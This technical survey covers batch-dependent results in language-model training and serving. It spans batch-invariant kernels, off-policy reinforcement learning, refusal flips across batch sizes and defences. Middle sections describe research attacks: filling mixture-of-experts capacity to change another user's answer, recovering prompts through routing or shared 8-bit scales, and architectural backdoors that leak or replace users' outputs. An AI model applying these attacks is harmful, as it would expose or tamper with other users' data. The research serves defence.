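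At least one leading laboratory, DeepSeek, has built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its model report, describes their overhead as minimal. For attention, one kernel processes a whole text on a single processor, and another spreads a text over several processors but combines the results in the same order as the first. DeepSeek gives debugging, stability and consistent behaviour after training as its reasons.

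### Reinforcement learning on slightly wrong probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Many systems use a fast serving program such as vLLM to write the answers and a separate training program to update the weights. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities.

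The usual method assumes that the answers come from the model in training. Write π(y) for the probability that the training program computes for an answer y, and R(y) for its reward. The update follows

E_{y∼π} [ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

which is an average over answers drawn from π. If the serving program actually draws from slightly different probabilities μ, training is "off-policy", and each answer needs a correcting weight:

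E_{y∼μ} [ (π(y)/μ(y)) · R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The ratio π/μ for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences can compound. If π were 0.1% higher than μ for every token, the ratio after 4,096 tokens would be about 60. In practice, the differences go in both directions and partly cancel.

Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of training a model on mathematics problems. The reward collapsed partway through training without the correction, but training was stable with it. Training was also stable without the correction when the serving and training programs gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, stayed at 0 in that run and around 0.001 in the run with the correction. The correction therefore prevented the collapse even though the probabilities still differed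 slightly.

Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, using a recipe that other researchers had already found to collapse. With the normal software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the success rate on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent's kernels in both programs, the probabilities matched exactly through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843, but training took 18% longer per token. The experiment shows that the mismatch can ruin training under unfavourable conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

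Other requests in the batch are only one source of the mismatch between serving and training. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, Xin and colleagues counted the tokens whose probabilities were identical in both. The share was between 1.0% and 47.7% with normal software, and between 9.9% and 63.9% when both programs were batch-invariant but used different kernels. It reached 100% only when both programs were batch-invariant and used the same kernels and settings. Batch invariance is still necessary, because a serving program whose results change with the batch can't consistently match a training program.

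Repeating a training run exactly is a different goal from keeping it on-policy. LMSYS reported two independent runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves, but such runs can still be off-policy if the serving and training programs differ in the same way each time.

### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference is the wrong default. They say a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. A model that gives a safe answer at temperature 0 may still give a dangerous one in a small share of random samples, and testing only one answer would miss this. They report that single-answer tests also understate what models can do, and that reasoning methods that compare several attempts perform worse if every attempt is the same. They also warn that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's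 safeguards once will do so every time.

They call bit-for-bit determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. For most other purposes, they prefer the weaker goals of keeping the distribution of answers the same across hardware and batches, and keeping the meaning and safety of answers the same even if the wording varies.

Most of these objections apply to temperature 0, or to tests that use only one answer, rather than to batch invariance. A batch-invariant server can still sample 1,000 different answers using 1,000 different seeds, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce each of them. The security concern is also weaker if users can't choose the seed.

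Rounding is also a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, the 992-to-8 split reflects the batches the server happened to form and is weak evidence of the probability the model assigned to each continuation. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numerical noise, which is a reason to remove the effect of the batch.

Their objection to the overhead of determinism is stronger. A user who wants a draft of a poem gains little from bit-for-bit repeatability, and Gond and colleagues use the same point to argue for offering determinism only to those who request it. How much this objection matters depends on the size of the overhead, which was 25% to 55% in SGLang's first tests and 4% to 17% in Detent's.

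## Refusal and accuracy tests under different batch conditions

Batch size can change a language model's test score because it affects rounding, which occasionally changes an answer. Scores are usually reported without the batch size. In published tests, accuracy changes by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to ten points. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from one researcher.

### Accuracy at three batch sizes

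In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0. Two were reasoning models, which write long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They ran each test in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

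Their best-known result is a 9% variation in accuracy, which is the standard deviation over all 12 set-ups for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The figure therefore mixes the effects of hardware and batch size. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 percentage points is less than three problems.

Their appendix lets us isolate the effect of batch size. The table shows the same model's accuracy, in percent, on A100 GPUs. All columns but the last use BF16, a 16-bit format. The last column gives the range of accuracy across all six set-ups in FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely.

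| Test | 2 GPUs, batch 8 | 2 GPUs, batch 16 | 2 GPUs, batch 32 | 4 GPUs, batch 8 | 4 GPUs, batch 16 | 4 GPUs, batch 32 | FP32, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| MATH500 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 86.6–87.0 |
| Programming, easy | 72.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 69.8 | 73.6 | 73.1–73.6 |
| Programming, medium | 28.2 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 30.1–30.6 |
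| Programming, hard | 5.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.9–5.7 |

On the same hardware, changing only the batch size changed the AIME score by 10 points (three problems) and the MATH500 score by up to 3.2 points (16 of 500 problems). No batch size was consistently best. A batch of 16 gave the best MATH500 score with four GPUs, but not with two.

Hardware mattered about as much as batch size. On AIME, the standard deviation across the three batch sizes was between 3.3 and 13.5 points, depending on the hardware. Across the four hardware set-ups, it was between 7.2 and 12.6 points, depending on the batch size. Number format had a larger effect than either, since FP32 removed nearly all the variation. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 bits, which needs 34% less memory than full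 FP32.

Averaging many random samples also reduces the variation between set-ups. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the BF16 average stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in all six set-ups. The FP32 average varied slightly more, from 53.4% to 55.6%, so the remaining variation was probably sampling noise.

Batch size had much smaller effects in other tests. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared the programs that run language models. They mostly used a batch size of one, to rule out batching as a cause of any differences, but repeated the GSM8K mathematics test with batches of four. No score changed by more than about half a point. The smaller effect is not surprising, because GSM8K is easier than AIME and has far more questions, and because they used FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16.

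The choice of program mattered far more than batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% across programs. Much of that gap came from the default settings of one program, Ollama, which added an extra token to the prompt and penalized repeated words. The programs also differed by 8.9 points in how often the same model gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards. Testers who fix the batch size but not the software may therefore leave the larger source of variation uncontrolled.

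### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Users of a hosted model can't set the batch size. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each on five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

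They also report a gap of more than 70 points between two hypothetical scores. One counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the other only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%. The gap measures how many questions had unstable answers. No two runs differed by that much, because most of the instability cancels out in a run's total score.

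These results are weak evidence about batching in particular. The models ran on other companies' servers, where hardware, software and load may all have varied, and Atil and colleagues write that they can only speculate about the cause. They got identical answers when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, one of which is batching. This suggests that the optimizations contributed to the variation.

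Longer answers were less stable in their tests. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran ten questions in batches of 2 to 16, varying the other prompts in the batch, and recorded each token's probability. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and by similar amounts in all four models, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. A model's answers should therefore be more stable if they are short or if the model is confident about most tokens. Reasoning models write long answers, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests their AIME scores varied more than those of the ordinary models.

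### Refusals in three small models

A model that is almost equally likely to refuse a request or comply could be sensitive to small shifts of this kind. Kadadekar tested this in four studies. The first covers three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored answers, at temperature 0 and batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for social bias. Questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness were the control, because batching might disturb all kinds of answers equally.

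An automatic scorer labelled each answer. Safety labels changed with the batch condition in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that refusals were especially likely to change. The same pattern appeared in a smaller repetition on prompts chosen for their sensitivity, where the rates were 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for capability.

Manual review found that 17 of the 63 candidate changes were real and the other 46 were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar's corrected rate of about 0.16% must be calculated from only part of the study, since 17 of all 31,410 answers would be only 0.05%.

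The review also weakens the comparison between safety and capability. A scorer that matches typical refusal phrases can misclassify a reworded refusal, while a multiple-choice answer is easy to score correctly. Scoring errors may therefore have inflated the safety figure more than the capability figure.

Sending requests at the same time does not guarantee that the server will batch them. Kadadekar therefore also submitted prompts as explicit lists, which the program has to process as a batch. Safety labels changed in 0.80% of cases, and the results matched those from the earlier method 99.4% of the time.

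### Fifteen models

The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and refusals no longer appeared fragile. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (0.94 times the rate). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. A model's safety training method did not predict this share (p = 0.942), though 15 models are too few to rule out a connection.

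The best predictor of the rate of safety changes was output instability, the share of answers whose text changed at all with the batch condition. The correlation was 0.909, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97. Some correlation is inevitable, because a safety label can change only if the text does. Output instability is still useful because measuring it only requires comparing texts, not judging whether each answer is safe.

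Most of the changes were toward refusal, which is reassuring. In 159 cases a model that had complied refused under the other batch condition, and in 81 cases the reverse happened. But Kadadekar used automatic scoring here, which the first study had shown can be unreliable.

### Different neighbours in the batch

In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. The batch size stayed at eight while the other prompts varied across five conditions, producing 14,250 records in total. The study detected no average effect. However, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate of change from the first study, so it would have missed an effect of the expected size.

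The server's records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If many of the others ran separately, the test would have missed part of any effect that exists.

Few answers changed, but of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe answers, 28 were towards the unsafe one. Such a shift can be too small to detect in the average. Suppose a model refuses 2,700 of 3,000 harmful requests when it receives them alone. In a batch, 28 refusals turn into compliance and 3 compliant answers turn into refusals. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 89.2%, far too little for a test with a threshold of 4.7 points to detect. Yet if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 200,000 trials.

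That calculation treats the 31 changes as independent, but they may not be, because they come from three conditions and one borderline prompt could account for three of them. The second study also found the opposite tendency in a larger number of changes. Kadadekar thinks the pattern is worth monitoring but does not yet justify controlling which requests share a batch.

Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on GSM8K with and without prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts begin with the same text. Like batching, prefix caching can change the order of calculation. The wording changed in 34% to 47% of answers, while the models' average accuracy changed by −0.1, 0.0 and +0.9 points. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or more went from wrong to right.

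### Removing the effect of the batch

In the fourth study, Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first study and ran them again on one server, with vLLM's batch-invariant mode off and then on.

| vLLM mode | Changed labels | Changed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

This is good evidence that the order of calculation caused the changes on that server. It does not show how often such changes occur, because the experiment used only prompts whose results had already changed. Thirty of the 55 texts did not change in normal mode either, so many of the original changes depended on conditions that the new run did not reproduce. The experiment also cannot separate real changes in behaviour from scoring errors, because both disappear when the text stays the same.

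All four studies come from a single workshop paper by one author. Only one person reviewed the 63 candidates. The batch-invariant test used only the three small models, one version of vLLM and one type of GPU. The paper warns against applying its results to very large models or to random sampling. It also reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, affected behaviour much more than batching did, and recommends testing for quantization effects first.

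### What a small flip rate does to a test

Suppose 0.2% of answers switch between right and wrong when the batch condition changes, which is slightly more than the corrected rate for the small models. A 500-question test would then have one switch on average, and a 37% chance of none. Each switch moves the score by 0.2 percentage points.

If one model answers 401 questions correctly and another answers 400, a change of batch condition has about a 35% chance of producing a tie or reversing their order, assuming each model's changes are equally likely to raise or lower its score. With a lead of five questions, or one percentage point, the chance is about 0.2%.

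The flip rate can be much higher. In Xin and colleagues' load test, 2.5% of the final answers changed. Some of these changes may not have affected whether the answer was correct, but the table uses 2.5% as a second case.

| In a test of 500 questions | 0.2% flip rate | 2.5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of changes | 1 | 12.5 |
| Typical shift in one model's score | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
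| Chance that a one-question lead disappears | 35% | 46% |
| Chance that a five-question lead disappears | 0.2% | 18% |

Even the larger shift is smaller than the standard error on 500 questions, which is about 1.8 points for a model that gets 80% right. Batching therefore rarely makes a solid result unreliable, but it is another reason not to rank models whose scores differ by only a few questions.

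A refusal test can be stricter. If a developer requires a model to refuse all 500 harmful requests, a change in one response can determine whether the model passes.

### Several questions in one prompt

In "batch prompting", a user puts several questions into one prompt to save money. Unlike server batching, which keeps the texts of separate requests apart, this lets the questions affect one another through ordinary attention, and batch-invariant kernels would not prevent it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, found that models can refuse harmful questions less reliably in these combined prompts.

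### Reporting the serving conditions

Most papers give too little information to tell whether serving conditions could explain a result. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 leading-conference papers whose authors had run language models themselves. Of the 2,257 without code, only 36% named the program that ran the model.

Some papers report their test conditions more fully. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, lists the serving program, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the decoding settings and the dates of the runs.

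Combining the recommendations of Pape and colleagues, Verma and Kadadekar, an evaluation report should state:

- the exact model and number format, the serving program and its version, and the type and number of GPUs
- the temperature, the limit on answer length and the number of runs
- the batch size or the limit on it, the number of simultaneous requests and what those other requests were
- whether prefix caching and a batch-invariant mode were on, and which attention kernel the server used
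- the result for each question as well as the average

According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), batch-invariant kernels remove the variation in results on one type of GPU, but the results can still differ on another type. Testers can't know most of these details for a hosted model, but they can report the provider, the model's full identifier, the date and all the settings they sent, and repeat important tests on different days.

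Results for each question let readers count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. For refusals, Kadadekar recommends testing ordinary questions alongside harmful ones, at the batch setting the finished product will use. Kadadekar also recommends reporting rare changes in one direction separately from the average.

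## Shared batches and privacy

When a server batches requests from different users, one user should not be able to change another's answer (integrity) or learn what another typed (confidentiality). The changes that batching causes by accident are mostly rare and harmless, but an attacker could choose requests that make them larger or more informative. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) compares shared AI hardware to early time-sharing computers, which needed new ways to keep users' data apart because they served many people at once.

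### Changing another user's answer

In a February 2024 paper, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that sharing a batch can compromise the integrity of a model's output. When the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have a capacity limit, one user's requests can fill the experts that another user's tokens need and so change the model's answer to that other user.

In a small demonstration, the researchers added a capacity limit to Mixtral-8x7B, a popular open MoE model that has no such limit by default and so is not exposed to the attack. Their attack made the model's most likely answer to a simple arithmetic question wrong. The same attacking requests also changed the answer to one of two similar questions. The model had given its original answer a probability of only 25.9%. The researchers say that such a tight limit would almost certainly harm answers to longer prompts.

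Hayes and colleagues assumed that the attacker supplies every other request in the batch, controls their order, always shares a batch with the victim's request and sees the scores behind the victim's answer. An ordinary customer of a hosted model can send many requests but normally can't do the rest. They call their work a proof of concept and say it is unclear whether such attacks are a practical risk.

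Removing the capacity limit fixes the problem completely but can waste memory and computation. The researchers also tested three partial remedies: shuffling the requests in each batch, giving the experts more spare capacity, and choosing experts at random according to the router's probabilities. Each stopped their attack, but none guarantees protection. For a sensitive request, an operator can also run the model twice, with the batch in a different order each time, and investigate any significant difference between the answers.

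### Recovering another user's prompt

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, by the same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini, followed in October 2024. They exploited the competition between requests under expert-choice routing to recover 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters across all the messages.

Reading a real prompt would be much harder. Each message was a single common English word, and the attacker had only 27 possibilities for each character. The researchers used just the first two layers of Mixtral and switched them to expert-choice routing. They also rounded some of the model's internal numbers to produce exact ties between tokens, and the attack relied on how one version of PyTorch resolves such ties.

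The attacker needed a full copy of the model, control over where requests went in the batch, and a way to have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside the attacker's own. Recovering each character took an average of up to about 100 queries to the target model, plus much more work on the copy. That work grows in proportion to 2^(DN) for D layers of N experts. With eight experts per layer, this is 65,536 for two layers and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for eight. Checking a message that the attacker had already guessed in full took only two queries.

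The researchers say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems, though they expect later work to make it more practical. Their main remedy is to keep different users' data independent within a batch. Randomizing the experts' capacity, the batch order or the routing would also disrupt the attack.

### Which routing rules are exposed

Both attacks depend on competition between requests for places in an expert, so exposure depends on the routing rule and on any capacity limit.

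| Routing rule | Can another request change a token's experts? |
|---|---|
| Token choice without a capacity limit | No |
| Token choice with a capacity limit | Yes, when an expert is full |
| Expert choice over the whole batch | Yes |
| Expert choice within one request | No |
| Expert Threshold without a capacity limit | No |
| Soft MoE | No |

Most current language models use token choice, so their exposure depends mainly on whether the serving software limits the experts' capacity. A capacity limit can also make an otherwise safe routing rule unsafe. Sun and colleagues added such a limit to Expert Threshold in their experiments to avoid running out of memory.

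### A leak that does not need experts

*Stealing User Prompts* describes it as "essentially impossible" for one user's data to affect another's output in a model without experts. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found an exception in the shared number scales that some servers use to store intermediate results in 8 bits. With one scale for the whole batch X, the step between neighbouring stored values is

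α = (max X − min X) / 255

If the values in a batch run from 0 to 5.1, the step between storable values is 0.02, and the software can store one user's value of 0.34 exactly. If another user's request contains the value 25.5, the step grows to 0.1 and the software rounds 0.34 to 0.3. The first user's output therefore depends on the second user's data.

Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover text from such traces. They tested three very small language models on passages of up to 20 tokens. They stopped any run that took longer than four hours and left those runs out of the accuracy figures.

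| Model | Source of the secret text | Runs finished | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories, like its training data | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 of 100 | 99.6% |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 of 100 | 100% |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 of 100 | 99.6% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 of 100 | 100% |

In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, the attacker identified the victim's picture in 58 of 60 trials when it was in a collection the attacker held. When the picture was not in the collection, the attacker named the right digit only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

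The batch held only the attacker's and the victim's requests, which stayed together while the model generated text. The attacker knew which model was running, saw the probability of the top token in their own output, and could test guesses either on a copy of the model or by filling whole batches with their own requests. Foerster and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on a live service. When they sent the same prompt to a hosted Llama model 20 times at temperature 0, the probabilities varied, and such noise could hide the signal. They expect larger batches to add noise but not to remove the weakness.

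Xin and colleagues list four exposed programs: vLLM in its default online FP8 mode, SGLang in an optional mode, and ONNX Runtime and PyTorch in their default dynamic settings. They recommend a separate scale for each token, which removes the leak. Separate scales also tend to be more accurate and can be faster.

A year earlier, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had found the same fault in public models, in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. They ran an automatic check of information flow on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. The check proved that 361 files keep the examples in a batch separate at the input size tested, and found that 269 do not, because of shared scales. It gave neither result for the other 1,050. The researchers thought this leak might be difficult to exploit, but the later attack shows that exploiting it is at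 least possible in small models.

Küchler and colleagues mainly study sabotage. Someone who alters a model's structure before an operator installs it can make the model send one user's answer to another user in the same batch, or replace a user's answer. The attack works in ordinary models without mixture-of-experts layers, but the attacker needs access to the model file and can't choose whose requests share a batch. The researchers see the main risk in copies that third parties convert or modify and then redistribute. They recommend using models from trusted sources and checking them before deployment.

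### What operators and users can observe

The computation can also reveal information to the people who run it. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a system for analysing private DNA sequences with an MoE model too large for a hospital's or laboratory's own computers. The institution runs the router and the other small parts of the model itself, and sends the experts' work, encrypted, to rented servers. The server operator can't read the sequence but has to know how many tokens each expert receives.

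The model has 24 layers of eight experts, so each stretch of 1,024 tokens produces 192 of these counts. From the counts alone, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Yang and Liu hide the counts with dummy tokens. If every expert in a layer appears as busy as the busiest one, the operator learns only one number per layer. Accuracy fell to 8.9%, and the servers had to process 1.38 times as many token slots. Full padding removes the leak but requires 2.71 times as many. Keeping users' requests in separate batches would not help, because no other user receives any information.

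An observer who can see which expert handled each token learns much more. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) studies this case but does not explain how an attacker would obtain the routing record, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that another program on the same machine can infer expert activity through the shared hardware, even if the attacker has no request in the batch.

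Users may also be able to learn about the provider. Fu and colleagues suggest that variation in a model's outputs could reveal its provider's hardware, batch size or load, but they did not test this. Foerster and colleagues cite studies that did identify a model's hardware and software from small numerical differences. Fu and colleagues also cite a method that customers could use to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise model by comparing outputs.

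### Ordinary bugs and known incidents

None of these papers reports a confirmed case in which a public service leaked one user's data to another through batch-dependent computation. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) mentions a major leak between ChatGPT users in 2023 but attributes it to a bug in the serving system.

Ordinary software bugs can send a complete reply or stored conversation to the wrong person. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a bug that let one client of a serving program restore another client's saved state in all 200 trials. The program apparently checked whether the client was allowed to connect, but not whether the state belonged to that client. Fixing the faulty code solves this kind of problem, but a batch leak can occur even when the software works as designed.

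Prefix caching can also leak information. The first new token arrives sooner when the start of a prompt is already cached, so an attacker can time responses to find out whether someone else recently sent the same text. The two requests need not share a batch, because the cache keeps results after the first request has finished. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) studies defences against this attack.

A user can also disrupt service for others without learning anything about them. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), one client sending valid requests almost completely blocked eight others for 47 minutes.

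### Training with a privacy guarantee

Training raises a different privacy question, which is whether someone with access to the finished model can learn about the examples used to train it. Differential privacy sets a limit on this. Tholoniat, Inan and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models*, give the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

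Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the result would probably have been much the same without any particular record.

The usual method computes a gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise. Removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether that example was included.

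BN breaks this argument because removing one example also changes the batch mean and variance, and through them the gradients of all the others. In a batch of m examples, each of the other m − 1 shortened gradients can change by up to 2C, so the total change could be as large as

C + 2(m − 1)C

For a batch of 100, this bound is 199C, which would require noise 199 times larger for the same guarantee. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) makes the underlying point that under BN an example has no gradient independent of its batch. Layer and group normalization avoid this problem.

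MoE models have a similar conflict. The auxiliary loss that balances the load multiplies two averages taken over the whole batch, and there is no obvious way to split the product into one part per example. Tholoniat and colleagues removed this loss, which was feasible because they started from a trained model whose router already balanced the load. With ε = 8, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.0% on judging film reviews and from 85.4% to 78.7% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These drops reflect the whole change to private training, including the added noise. The guarantee is loose, since ε = 8 allows a probability to change by a factor of e⁸, or almost 3,000.

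### Does batch normalization make networks memorize?

Doan and colleagues also tested how BN affects memorization. They gave some training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Image classifiers with BN generally learned more of these labels than the same classifiers without it.

Networks with BN were also more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether an example was in the training data. The attack's AUROC was at least 3% higher on average when 1% of the training images were outliers, and at least 4% higher when 5% were. The difference remained between networks with equal accuracy on ordinary images.

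They explain this with a simplified network. For an outlier that has little in common with the rest of its batch, BN multiplies the speed of memorization by about

(γ/σ)² · κ², with κ = 1 − (1 + t²)/m

Here γ is the layer's learned scale, σ is the batch's standard deviation, and t is the outlier's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations. With γ/σ = 2, t = 5 and m = 256, the model memorizes the outlier about 3.2 times faster. The factor κ comes from the gradient's dependence on the shared statistics and is always below 1, so in this case that dependence slightly slows memorization.

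Layer, group and instance normalization also increased memorization in their tests. These methods don't share statistics between examples, so the effect doesn't depend on that sharing. The study is therefore evidence about what a trained model reveals about its training data, and it does not show that information leaks between examples in the same batch.

Doan and colleagues propose penalizing large values of γ/σ during training. In their tests, a network learned almost none of the wrong labels with the penalty, compared with all of them without it, and accuracy on the correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%.

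Batch statistics can reveal training data more directly in federated learning, where several parties train one model by sharing gradients instead of their data. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2021 study that reconstructed individual training images from the average gradient of a batch. BN statistics made the reconstruction easier because they describe the same images the attacker is trying to recover.

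## What the cases share and how leakage is detected

In all these cases, an operation combines values from inputs that the model was expected to process separately. The cases differ in what information passes between the inputs and whether the model can learn to use it during training.

| Case | What mixes the inputs | What passes between them | Can training learn to use it? | Present in normal use? | Outcome |
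|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical video | BN over the frames of a clip | Signs of an instrument in later frames | Yes | No, BN uses population statistics | Training task solved by a shortcut |
| Contrastive learning | BN on each GPU | Which group of images a representation comes from | Yes | No | Training task solved by a shortcut |
| Object detection | BN over the regions of a photograph | Features of related regions | Probably | Only if BN uses the photograph's own statistics | Training task solved by a shortcut |
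| Image benchmarks | BN with batch statistics at test time | Classes or general appearance of the other test images | Yes, if training batches follow the same pattern | Only if users' images arrive in similar batches | Higher test score |
| Sequence packing | Attention, or a state carried across documents | Text of other documents | Yes, if the documents are related | No, if each prompt has its own context | Mostly distraction; lower loss if texts repeat |
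| Expert choice in left-to-right models | Competition for places in an expert | Hints about later tokens | Yes | No, later tokens do not exist yet | Training task solved by a shortcut |
| Batched serving, including refusal and accuracy tests | Order of addition | Effects of the number and length of other requests | No | Yes | Changed output |
| Privacy between users | Competition for experts, or a shared number scale | Traces of another user's text | Not needed, an attacker interprets them | Yes, on servers with these designs | Disclosure or a manipulated answer |

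Sequence packing fits the four outcomes least well, because unrelated text harms the model mostly by adding noise to its context. The object detection entry includes the word "probably" because unrepresentative batches could also explain those results.

### Why training makes the difference

During training, gradient descent can adjust the weights both to put information into a shared channel and to read it out. When the channel appears only in serving, the weights are already fixed and have not been trained to use it. Other requests in the batch then mostly add noise, unless an attacker chooses requests and analyses the results to extract information.

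Mixing information across samples during training does not always produce a shortcut. Wu and Johnson write that models may exploit the batch when the other samples carry useful information. Karpathy (2019) observes in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that when a programming error mixes unrelated examples, the network usually still trains fairly well because it learns to ignore the other examples.

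A small linear model can show both results. Suppose it predicts an answer y as

ŷ = a · x₁ + b · x₂

where x₁ is a cue in the current video frame and x₂ is a signal that leaks from a later one. All three quantities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between the cue and the leaked signal, 0.8 between the leaked signal and the answer, and 0.4 between the cue and the answer. Minimizing the squared error gives

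a = (0.4 − 0.5 · 0.8) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0

b = (0.8 − 0.5 · 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.8

The model ignores the cue because the leaked signal already contains all the predictive information in the cue. Its average squared error is 0.36 in training. In use, x₂ is not available and a constant 0 replaces it, so the model always predicts 0 and its error rises to 1. A model trained on the cue alone would have a = 0.4 and an error of 0.84 in both training and use, which is worse than the leaking model in training but better in use.

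If x₂ instead comes from an unrelated example, its correlations with x₁ and y are 0. The same formulas give a = 0.4 and b = 0, so the model learns to give the neighbour no weight.

Wu and Johnson warned in 2021, a year before the surgical study, that this kind of exploitation might be possible when a batch contains frames from one video clip or, in reinforcement learning, several moments from one attempt at a task.

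### Changing the other examples

The simplest test is to run an example alone and then in a batch, and compare the outputs. An exact comparison can detect both rounding differences and real mixing, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The result is also hard to interpret for BN in training mode, because a batch of one has unusual statistics. The few-shot image models had the same problem.

A more informative test keeps the batch size and the length of every input fixed and replaces only the content of the other examples. Hajaj and Gillies ran this kind of test by putting one misclassified image into ten different batches, and got ten different labels. If an output changes only with the number or length of the other inputs, rounding is the more likely cause.

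Testers can also remove rounding differences by having the server add numbers in a fixed order, which eliminated all the label changes in Kadadekar's comparison. Or they can repeat the test at higher precision. FP32 has 16 more significant bits than BF16, so its rounding steps are 65,536 times smaller. A difference that stays about the same size in FP32 probably comes from the model's formulas.

Replacement tests can miss leaks that occur only under certain conditions. A capacity limit has no effect until an expert is full, and a shared number scale changes only if a replacement alters the batch's largest or smallest value. A thousand ordinary replacements might therefore miss a leak that one unusual input would reveal, so tests should include extreme inputs and batches that fill experts to capacity.

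Reordering the batch can show that a request's position affects which tokens an expert drops, or that earlier questions in a shared context affect later answers. But it can't detect a leak through batch normalization (BN), because the batch's mean and variance are the same in any order. A network could get all its answers from the other examples through BN and still pass this test.

If one of these tests finds influence, a further test is needed to determine whether that influence carries usable information. One option is to train a simple classifier to predict a property of the neighbours from the output. Another is to set a task that can be solved only by using the batch, as Rivoir and colleagues did with their pairs of zeros and ones.

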